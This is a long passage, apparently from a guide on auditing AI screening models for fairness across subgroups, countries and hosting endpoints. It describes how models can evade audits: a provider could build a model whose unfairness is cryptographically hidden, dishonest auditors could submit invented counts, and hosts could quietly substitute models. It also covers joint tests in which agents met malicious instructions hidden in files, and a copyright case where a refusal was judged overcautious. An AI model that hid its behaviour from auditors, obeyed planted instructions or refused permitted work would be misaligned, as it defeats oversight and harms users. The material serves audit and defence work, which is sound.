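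Kearns and colleagues then show that searching for an unfair subgroup is equivalent to a well-known learning problem. Suppose a model advances half of all applicants, but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The group's unfairness is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 0.04, and everyone else advances at 55%. Someone who predicts the model's decisions from group membership alone, guessing "rejected" for members and "advanced" for everyone else, would be right for 70% of members and 55% of the others. That is 58% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

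An unfair group therefore yields a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance. Conversely, if membership of a group predicts the decisions better than chance, that group's rate differs from the overall rate. Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the family fits the decisions well, and "weak" because the rule only has to do slightly better than chance.

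Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of yes/no attributes, so under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can find an unfair subgroup in every dataset. But the equivalence also holds for each dataset separately. If an ordinary method such as logistic regression can predict the decisions from the protected attributes, it has also found a group that the model treats differently. The auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions, and doesn't have to know what other information the model uses.

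Kearns and colleagues tried the idea on records of 1,994 US communities, using 122 features to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. They treated 18 attributes as protected, mostly measures of racial composition and of income by race. A learning program and an auditing program took turns for thousands of rounds. The auditing program used linear regression to look for a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate, meaning the share of lower-crime communities that the model labelled high-crime. If the unfairness exceeded a set limit, the learning program's next model was penalized for it.

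Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The resulting models ranged from an error of 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no unfairness that the auditing program could find. These results are encouraging, but they come from the same communities the models were trained on, and the auditing program may have missed some groups.

### What a search can guarantee

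Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression isn't guaranteed to find the worst group, even in principle. They have a similar objection to integer-programming solvers, which look for the best solution under a set of constraints. Rounding errors and shortcuts in the search can make a solver miss a harmed group, so an auditor can't treat its failure to find one as proof that none exists.

Hsu and colleagues therefore asked whether the search gets easier when the data follow a simple distribution. They assume that the protected attributes are independent numbers, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and that a subgroup is a halfspace, meaning everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cut-off. A halfspace is homogeneous if the cut-off is the average weighted sum, so that the subgroup contains exactly half the population. For homogeneous halfspaces, they give an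 algorithm that finds a group whose gap is within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest one. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, its running time grows only as a power of the number of attributes.

But that power rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The algorithm needs on the order of $d^{\,\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ samples, where "poly" is some polynomial. To get within 3 points, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.015. Even if the exponent were only $1/\varepsilon$, ten attributes would require more than $10^{66}$ samples. The method is therefore efficient in theory, but regulators can't use it in practice.

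Auditing is harder when the cut-off can be anywhere. Hsu and colleagues base their proof of this on Learning With Errors, the problem of distinguishing noisy equations with a hidden solution from pure noise. If this problem is hard, as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish a model that is fair to every halfspace from one that is noticeably unfair to at least one of them, even if the algorithm doesn't have to name the group. In the proof, the model's decisions alternate along a secret direction in the space of attributes and look random to anyone who doesn't know that direction. In principle a provider could build such a model on purpose, although the harmed group would probably not be one that any law protects.

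*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to homogeneous halfspaces. The extension applies when the required precision tightens as the number of attributes grows, so it is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works at a fixed precision.

Real protected attributes seldom fit these assumptions. Sex and disability status are usually recorded as categories, and women over 50 are not half of all applicants. Hsu and colleagues note that an auditor can test whether the data have the properties their algorithm needs, but data with yes/no attributes would fail that test. They also say that combinations like "female and over 50" are a more natural target than halfspaces, and leave them to future work.

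If a search finds a harmed group, the auditor can confirm it by sending new queries about that group and counting the answers. A search that finds nothing may still have missed a harmed group, so it makes sense to check every combination that the law clearly recognises, one by one, and to use learning methods only to look for harm beyond that list.

### Small groups and false alarms

Even checking every subgroup can mislead, because small subgroups can have extreme rates by chance. Suppose a fair model advances 30% of applicants regardless of subgroup, and an audit set of 6,000 résumés contains five from each of 1,200 subgroups. The chance that the model advances nobody in a given subgroup is $0.7^5$, or 17%, so about 200 subgroups will appear to be completely excluded. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where statistical uncertainty exceeds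 the disparity being measured.

Selecting the worst group makes this problem worse. *CIFA* (2026), a framework for auditing face-analysis models, combines demographic attributes with contextual ones and ranks the resulting groups by how far the model's performance drops. This can reveal failures that neither kind of attribute shows alone. But if a fair screening model advances 30% of applicants in every group, and the auditor tests 50 applicants from each of 1,200 groups, the lowest observed rate will typically be around 10% by chance. The auditor has to test the worst group again on new data before reporting its rate.

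Significance tests solve the problem only if the auditor corrects for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, testing 1,200 groups on a fair model produces about 60 false alarms, and testing 59,049 produces nearly 3,000. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A gap as large as the one for older women in the table has a probability of about 0.0008 of arising by chance. That is below the corrected threshold for the 27 combinations of three attributes (about 0.0019), but above the threshold for the 81 combinations of four (about 0.0006).

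Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less wasteful correction that takes account of the overlap between groups. It produces error margins that hold for all groups at once:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit set, with replacement, so that some records appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate how far each group's gap has moved from its value in the original data, adjust for group size, and record the largest movement.
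3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below. That value sets the margin for every group.

Without careful scaling, the margins were uselessly wide for all but the largest groups. Cherian and Candès fix this for groups above a chosen share of the data (1% in their experiments), but the margins still widen quickly for smaller groups. The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In one simulation, margins designed to hold 90% of the time held in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% with 1,600.

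Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging possible harm. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the groups by strength of evidence and relaxes the threshold as more qualify. With 1,200 groups and a 10% limit, a lone harmed group needs a p-value below about 0.00008, but if 60 groups qualify together, the one with the weakest evidence needs only 0.005. Applied to COMPAS records of 6,781 people, the method flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 points above average.

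Cherian and Candès justify the weaker guarantee by arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. That is reasonable for an internal review, but less so when a flag leads to a fine. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) propose one test for certifying that a gap exceeds the tolerance and another for screening, where missing a violation is the greater worry. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the screening test found 58% of them and the certification test found 19%. About 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the certification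 test's.

A regulator can use both tests, first screening and then certifying the flagged groups on data not used for screening. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit set this way when the list of possible groups is infinite. If the auditor can query the model, it is better to write more résumés for the suspected groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* points out that reliable estimates for many groups require uniform information across all of them, so even an auditor who chooses queries well needs data on every group. Measuring the rate for each of the 1,200 subgroups to within 5 points, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 1,700 résumés per subgroup, or two million in total. That may be feasible with generated résumés, but few employers have that many real applicants.

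Requiring statistical significance can also reward a provider for having little data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. For the older women in the table, a simple 95% margin is 7.3 points, so 8.5 points of the 15.8-point gap would count. With the same rates but only ten such applicants, none of it would count. The score also averages over subgroups, so one badly treated group among hundreds hardly changes it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) designs metrics, also based on hypothesis tests, that encourage collecting more data. A regulator could get a similar effect by requiring the provider to show that each large subgroup's gap is within tolerance, so that missing data count against the provider.

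### When group membership is unknown

All these methods assume the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Often the auditor doesn't, because employers never asked, applicants declined to answer, or the law restricts the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. Tang and colleagues list missing sensitive attributes as an open problem for their method and note that reliable substitutes can be hard to find.

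A common substitute is a guess, such as inferring sex from a first name and age from a graduation year. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually shrink the gap. If the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions within each true group, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (a - b)$$

where $a$ is the share of true members among people the auditor labels as members, and $b$ is the share of true members among everyone else. Suppose the guess correctly identifies 90% of women aged 50 and over and 95% of other applicants. Because older women are only 5% of applicants, fewer than half of those labelled as older women really are. The 15.8-point gap shrinks to about 7.6 points. The smaller the group, the worse this gets, so guessed attributes are least reliable for the subgroups that are already hardest to measure.

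The auditor can correct for this if a sample of applicants volunteers their true attributes, but the assumption about errors may still fail. A name-based guess is most accurate for people with distinctive names, and a biased screener may treat those same people worst. The measured gap could then be too large or too small.

Generated résumés avoid the problem, since the auditor decides what each one reveals about the applicant. They also suit a search for subgroup failures in a language model, because the auditor can vary sex, age and ethnicity together and apply the same search and correction methods to the answers. The evidence for those methods comes from tables of records, simulations and, for *CIFA*, face images, so it is less certain how well they work on free-text résumés. A résumé can also signal sex through a name, a pronoun or a women's college, and the model may respond differently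 to each. As with name-swapped pairs, only real applicants' records can show how often the model rejects older women in practice.

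## Measuring behaviour that differs by place, and pooling several auditors' results

The same screening model can behave differently for an employer in Germany than for one in India. To find out how it treats applicants in each country, a regulator has to measure its behaviour, or combine other auditors' measurements of it, in both places.

### Why one model behaves differently in different places

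Language is the most obvious reason for a system to behave differently in different places. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight language models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, using each of the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 58.3% for a Llama model and 50.0% for a Mistral model. The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh. However, it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers, and counting refusals as "no" would lower it to about 48%. An auditor who drops refusals from the data can therefore badly misjudge a difference between languages.

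Models are also more accurate about some countries than others. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models in several languages on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US. Average accuracy in English was about 30 points lower for Nigeria, and it was lower for Nigeria in every other language too, so translating the questions doesn't solve the problem. A screening model with a similar weakness might recognise a British university but not a Nigerian one.

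The right answer sometimes depends on the place because the law differs. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions like this that don't name a country, such as what the minimum wage is. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots assumed Chinese institutions more often when asked in Chinese, and US institutions more often when asked in English. The pattern held when the researchers removed any one model or any one topic. An Indian applicant who asks in English about notice periods could well get an answer based on US rules.

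Regional settings and personalisation can also affect how a system behaves. A provider may switch off a feature in one country, a host may add its own filter, and an online platform may choose what to show based on a user's location and history.

Finally, the inputs differ between places. *Invisible Filters* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 job interview transcripts from India and the UK, with names and cities replaced by placeholders. GPT-4o scored the Indian transcripts lower on all four job-related measures, and Gemini did so on all but self-promotion. The paper attributes the lower scores to a preference for Western styles of speaking. That may be right, but the Indian and UK transcripts come from different interviewees, so differences in the quality of their answers could explain part of the gap.

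### A location-based audit, step by step

The auditor first divides the population into strata, or groups to sample separately. Countries are natural strata for a regulator because laws apply country by country. Language or region may matter more inside a country, as the Swiss votes show, but each extra division multiplies the number of strata the audit must sample.

Next, the auditor needs to see what the platform shows people in each stratum. One option is to use test accounts, often called sock puppets, which are programs that imitate users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. Researchers write scenarios that fix a user's profile and actions, have bots or recruited people carry them out, and record how the platform responds. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used test accounts to study what YouTube shows new users across Kyrgyzstan.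 Its researchers preferred them to large-scale surveillance of Kyrgyz children, which they considered ethically fraught.

The other option is to recruit real users, who either follow a script or donate records of what the system has already shown them. Donated data come from real histories that a test account can't easily imitate. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and two volunteers in different countries differ in many ways besides their location. Test accounts are better for finding out whether place causes a difference, and donated data for measuring how much of that difference people encounter. For the screening model, the test accounts would be employers' accounts with each host, and the donated data would be records of real applications.

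The auditor then changes one factor at a time. This is difficult because moving a test from Germany to India tends to change the network address, language, currency and résumé style together. The auditor can first send an identical English résumé and job description from both countries, then translate them while keeping the location fixed, and finally substitute a typical Indian résumé. If the answers change at the first step, the location or the account is the cause, not the applicant.

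*Same question, different history* (2026) audited how language models treat questions of national identity and credit. The researchers sent 1,380 prompts to eleven models from China, the US and Europe, five times each, for about 75,900 responses. The models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the audit can't separate the effect of the question's language from the effect of the answer's. It also doesn't test the effect of the user's location, because all the queries went through one commercial interface. *NaijaFacts* asks about every country in every language, so its Nigerian deficit can't be a by-product of asking about Nigeria in a different language from the other countries.

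Translation also introduces errors. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, then repeated the test with a second, independent translation. Most differences between languages remained, but Mistral Large's shift between English and Spanish on economic questions shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points on the questionnaire's scale and was no longer statistically robust. Auditors can check for such errors with little effort by testing a second translation of a subset of the prompts.

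The auditor should also repeat queries, because a language model can answer the same question differently even when the location stays the same. Suppose the auditor sends each résumé twice from Germany and once from India. The two German answers disagree on 4% of résumés, and the first German answer disagrees with the Indian one on 7%. Without the repeat, the auditor might attribute all 7 percentage points to location, when only about 3 exceed the noise. The auditor should repeat some queries from India too, where the noise may be larger, and alternate between countries during the test so that a model update partway through isn't mistaken for a difference between countries.

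The last step is to compare the gaps themselves. If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are the gaps between men and women in two countries, measured on separate résumés, then

$$\text{SE}(\hat g_1 - \hat g_2) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(\hat g_1)^2 + \text{SE}(\hat g_2)^2}$$

Suppose the gap is 6 points in Germany and 2 in India, each with a margin of error of 5 points. These results aren't enough to conclude that the model behaves worse in Germany, even though only the German gap is distinguishable from zero, because the difference between the two gaps is 4 points with a margin of 7.1. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 1,537 résumés per group in each country, twice as many as it takes to measure a single country's gap with the same margin.

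### The cost of covering every country

A margin of 5 points in one country takes about 768 queries per group when rates are near one half. For two groups in each of the EU's 27 countries, the total is

$$2 \times \frac{1.9208}{0.05^2} \times 27 \approx 41{,}500$$

A regulator that wanted only the average gap across the EU would need about 1,537 queries. Malta would get about two of them if they were divided by population. Dividing them equally would give each country 57, with a margin of error of about 26 points for any one country. A sample large enough for a precise EU-wide figure can therefore be too small to provide much information about most individual countries.

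With 41,500 queries, each country's margin holds 95% of the time, but the chance that all 27 hold together is only $0.95^{27}$, or 25%. A Bonferroni correction raises that chance to at least 95% but requires about 105,000 queries. Separate figures for each of the three hosting companies would triple that number. Auditors also need to weight the equal national samples before combining them into an EU figure, since otherwise Malta's applicants would count as much as Germany's.

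These numbers are practical for short queries to a language model, but not if people have to read the answers or if each query needs a realistic local résumé. Screening every country with a smaller sample first, as with subgroups, would save queries but miss some moderate gaps, so the auditor should report the smallest gap it could reliably have detected.

### What EU platform rules ask for

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year and undergo independent audits. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, set out what the Act and its detailed audit rules require of samples. Auditors must justify their sample size and technique, and link them to the risk of failing to detect a problem. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic factors,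 and the Act calls for presenting systemic risks by member state as well as for the whole Union. A single EU-wide random sample would make it very difficult to present risks by member state.

Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish samples taken before a platform moderates its content, which show what users upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what other users see. Platforms delete some content everywhere and block other content only in certain countries, so a sample taken after moderation in France can include a post that is blocked in Germany. Comparing the two kinds of sample shows what moderation removed and where. Similarly, if an employer's software rejects applicants without a work permit before they reach the hiring model, a sample of the model's decisions will not include them.

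Sekwenz and colleagues recommend making the judgements by combining samples designed for each risk with legal analysis of the content, and they argue that no single method suits every platform. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for the regulator to compare platforms, because each can justify a different sample.

Platforms have so far paid little attention to geography in their own risk assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, reviewed three rounds of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), it reported that none adequately and systematically addressed the differences between EU countries. TikTok's 2023 assessment included only two national case studies, on Spain and France. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok said it takes local risks and linguistic differences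 into account, but gave no evidence of which risks were local or in what way. X had no content moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, and several platforms had none for Maltese or Irish. ECNL also found no discussion of how platforms deal with widely spoken languages that aren't official EU languages, such as Catalan, Arabic, Turkish and Romani.

The number of moderators is only indirect evidence, since automated moderation might work well in a language that has no moderators. The platforms could show whether it does by publishing error rates for each language. TikTok reports more than 98% accuracy for automated moderation across all EU languages, but an overall figure can hide poor accuracy in a small language. If 0.1% of posts were in one such language and the system got half of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points.

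### Joint tests across languages

No government AI institute has native speakers of every language it might need to test, so institutes have run joint tests through a network that includes Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its tests measure whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages, not whether the model treats groups of people equally, but the design problems are the same.

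*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second test. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Native speakers judged whether each response was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Responses in English were usually acceptable most often, but on privacy English trailed the best-scoring language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

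Translating a test isn't enough. One prompt, for example, was meant to check whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in a work by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, where the copyright had expired in 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. Helping was therefore legal, and refusing was overcautious. The wording of refusals also differs between languages. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, refusals tended to be indirect because a flat refusal would seem rude, so software that searched for a phrase such as "I can't" would probably undercount them.

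The institutes also tested whether a language model could replace the human judges. The model disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. If an auditor relied on the model alone, a measured difference between Japanese and English could come entirely from the scoring. The model needs calibrating in each language, just as it does for each group of applicants.

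*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third and latest test, which moved from testing conversations to testing agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to do in a way that leaked private information. Depending on the language, the first agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the second passed 14% to 35%.

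With 156 tasks, the first agent's pass rate in a language has a standard error of about 4 points. If the agent were equally safe in all nine languages, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 12 points by chance. The observed difference is 24 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the agent's safeguards may not be the cause. Translators had to decide which parts of each tool's code to translate, and a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. For some tasks, an agent that couldn't use its tools counted as failing the safety test. The scorers also differed between languages, and the results come from a single run. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, and they consider the findings on method more important than the scores.

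Model judges did worse on agents than on conversations. The two judges disagreed with people on an average of about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so applying a single correction factor for leniency to all languages would make the Mandarin results less accurate.

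The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists comparability among its main subjects, covering both how evaluators generate a model's answers and how they score them. In an accompanying post, France's AI evaluation institute recommends starting with light tests and testing further only where those show a signal. This approach also takes the fewest resources to cover 27 countries.

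### Adding up counts from several auditors

The institutes could share their prompts because the prompts contained no private data. Employers, hospitals and regulators that hold real people's records often can't do the same. They can still combine their results, because a demographic parity gap depends only on four counts: how many members of each group an auditor tested, and how many of them got a favourable decision. Each auditor $i$ queries the model with its own records and sends only these counts. If $A_i$ is the number of men tested and $a_i$ the number whom the model advanced, with $B_i$ and $b_i$ the same for women, the pooled gap is

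$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots}{A_1 + A_2 + \cdots} - \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \cdots}{B_1 + B_2 + \cdots}$$

This is exactly the gap that one auditor would find with all the records in one place. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps generally gives a different answer, and the difference can be extreme. Suppose an auditor in Germany and an auditor in India each test 100 applicants:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Gap |
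|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 |
| India | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 |
| Both | 82 of 100 (82%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 64 points |

The arithmetic is correct. The model advances far more applicants in Germany, and most of the men are in Germany. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups creates, removes or reverses a difference. In the best-known real example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. The gap arose largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

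The national figures show whether the model treats men and women differently within a country, which is what a German or Indian regulator usually needs to know. The pooled figure shows whether men in the whole population get favourable decisions more often than women, whatever the cause. Interpreting the 64-point gap requires finding out why the model rejects 90% of applicants in India. If the Indian jobs have many more applicants per vacancy, the pooled gap mostly reflects the labour market. If the model marks down Indian résumés, it is treating a whole country's applicants badly, which an audit comparing men with women within India will not reveal.

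The same thing can happen inside one country when one employer is much more selective than another. Auditors should therefore label their counts by country and, where privacy allows, by employer and type of job, so that the regulator can calculate both kinds of figure. But very small counts can identify people. If an employer reports testing one woman over 60 and advancing none, anyone who knows she applied learns that she did not advance.

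### When some auditors are dishonest

Someone who receives only counts cannot tell whether they are real. In the German example, the model advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, a gap of 5 percentage points when the tolerance was 3. If another participant, secretly working for the provider, claims to have tested 100 women and seen 60 advance, the women's rate rises to 310 of 1,100, or 28.2%. The gap falls to 1.8 points, and the model passes.

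Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, measured how serious this problem is and proposed a defence called AUDITOPUS. In one of their audits, a small language model labelled online comments as toxic or not. It flagged 20.8% of the comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. The researchers divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors. When the auditors' collections were nearly alike, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap spanned 14 points. When the collections differed strongly, that spread grew to 181 points, nearly the whole possible range from −100 to +100, and many auditors estimated a gap in the wrong direction.

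Summing the counts recovers the true gap if every auditor is honest. But with two dishonest auditors among 22, a single exchange of invented counts brought the estimate within the 5-point tolerance, and a third exchange pushed it past zero. Although the standard remedy is to discard unusual reports, honest auditors with unusual records look much like dishonest ones here, and discarding their counts can remove people no other auditor covered.

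AUDITOPUS instead compares each auditor with its own past. The audit takes place in rounds, with no central authority:

1. Each auditor draws 300 unused records at random from its own collection, queries the model, and adds the results to its running counts.
2. It signs the counts and sends them to a few other auditors, who pass them on.
3. Each auditor checks every new batch against the same sender's earlier reports. It looks at the share of queries from the first group and at the rate of favourable decisions in each group.
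4. It gives the batch a weight that depends on the largest deviation, and adds the weighted counts to its own estimate of the gap.

For a favourable rate, if the earlier reports suggest a rate $q$ and the new batch contains $s$ favourable decisions among $m$ queries, the deviation in standard deviations and the resulting weight are

$$z = \frac{s - mq}{\sqrt{mq(1-q)}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

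where $S$ is the largest of the three deviations, ignoring the sign and capped at 8. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection, so its reports change little. The simulated cheat starts with neutral counts and then adjusts its numbers each round to cancel what the honest auditors report. If it jumps from a rate of one half to 150 favourable decisions out of 150, it is about 12 standard deviations from its own history, and the batch gets a weight of 1/81.

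The researchers tested this on the comments and on a set of short biographies, from which another language model guessed people's occupations. Every model they audited was unfair by the 5-point standard. They ran each audit with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones:

| Method | Unfair model passed, biographies | Average error, biographies | Unfair model passed, comments | Average error, comments |
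|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 0.158 | 97% | 0.156 |
| Median of auditors' rates | 24% | 0.135 | 48% | 0.180 |
| Mean without the extremes | 41% | 0.090 | 59% | 0.171 |
| AUDITOPUS | 3% | 0.034 | 26% | 0.034 |

AUDITOPUS cut the average error by 78% on both datasets, compared with no defence. When the true gap was 14.8 points or more, it never passed an unfair model, even when 19 of the 39 auditors cheated.

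All of AUDITOPUS's failures came from models only slightly outside the tolerance. One model had a true gap of 6.0 points between comments that mentioned Black people and comments that mentioned white people. When every auditor was honest, AUDITOPUS classified it as fair in half the runs, because chance deviations had reduced the weight of some honest reports. When some auditors cheated, it did so in 78% of runs. The German regulator in the running example faces a similar case, with a 5-point gap and a 3-point tolerance, so AUDITOPUS would offer limited protection there.

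The results also depend on assumptions that a regulator would have to check. The first is that somebody approves every auditor and knows its identity, since otherwise one company could join under many names. The second is that each dishonest auditor works with the provider but not with other dishonest auditors. This is doubtful, because a provider that recruits three auditors can easily give them all the same plan. The experiments also assume that the model gives auditors the same answers it gives everyone else.

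A participant that lies consistently might still pass the consistency check. The one that reported 60 advances among 100 women, for example, could report 60% in every batch. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade checks of this kind in other settings, but argue that here such an attacker can no longer adjust to the honest reports. It may not need to, because a provider can measure its own model's gap beforehand and estimate the false rate that would cancel it.

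The honest auditors' combined records must also represent the population that the model serves. If only large employers with careful hiring departments join, even honest counts will describe the wrong applicants. Quotas can also distort the result. In a test with no dishonest auditors, auditors with collections of very different sizes each drew 300 records per round, reusing records when they ran out. They measured a gap of 15.7 points instead of 22.8 because small collections counted as much as large ones. Using each record only once fixed this, because the large collections kept contributing records after the small ones had run out.

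A regulator with the legal power to inspect records can use a simpler check: require auditors to keep their queries, then send a random sample of them to the model again. If the participant had used real résumés but invented the answers, the model would advance only about five of every 20 women the participant had reported as advanced. The rerun wouldn't catch a participant who tested only strong female candidates, since those answers would be real. To detect that kind of selection, the regulator would have to compare the tested records with the employer's full list of applicants.

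## Checking which model each endpoint serves, and when it changes

An audit measures the system that answered its queries. In the running example, three hosting companies offer the screening model under the same name. A 5-point gap measured at one endpoint is evidence about the other two only if all three run the same model in the same way.

### What a model's name leaves open

A host can run the same model in many ways. It can store the weights at lower precision (quantization), which cuts costs and slightly changes the answers. It can adjust the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, or penalise repeated words. It can add a system prompt to every request, giving the model instructions that the customer may never see. Some models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way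 to audit whether customers get the level they paid for.

A host may also serve a different model from the one named or audited, which is called model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two motives. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and a host with overloaded servers may send requests to a less busy model.

Changes can also happen by accident or without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three incidents the same year, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok. In January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, though it announced this in a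 public changelog.

An audit finding holds only for the version and settings tested. For the screening model, the auditor should record the host, dates, model version, numerical precision, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and note any that the host would not disclose.

### An identity test, step by step

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the answers usually gave the correct family and developer, but were correct about size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt that identified the model as Meta's Llama often changed even the family given in the answer.

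Checking for identical answers doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most probable next word, then compared answers from several hosts with those from their own copies of the models. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

An identity test therefore compares distributions of answers. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer, the test starts from the assumption that

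$$P_{\text{endpoint}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

and looks for evidence against it:

1. The auditor collects reference answers from a trusted copy of the model. This can be a copy on the auditor's own computers or the provider's official endpoint.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint under test, requesting the same settings.
3. The auditor calculates a distance between the two collections of answers. Model equality testing, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, bases this distance on how often two answers have the same token (a word or part of one) in the same position.
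4. The auditor pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new collections and recalculates the distance. After about 1,000 repetitions, the auditor raises an alarm if the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones.

If the endpoint and the reference have the same distribution, this procedure gives a false alarm 5% of the time. False alarms add up over repeated tests, so an auditor who checks three endpoints every month should use a stricter threshold or require a second failure on new prompts.

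Quantized copies are particularly hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish text generated by four original models from text generated by their quantized versions, but its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Model equality testing could detect a quantized copy of a large model, but not when only 20% of the answers came from that copy.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

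An honest host can also fail an identity test, because it may use a different temperature or system prompt from the reference. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test a composite null hypothesis, that the answers fit at least one of a range of legitimate deployments.

Their method uses the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the answer's score is

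$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A different temperature or a repetition penalty shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores sum to roughly zero, which removes most of the shared shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

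To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of unusual answers that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, then uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 unusual answers out of 200.

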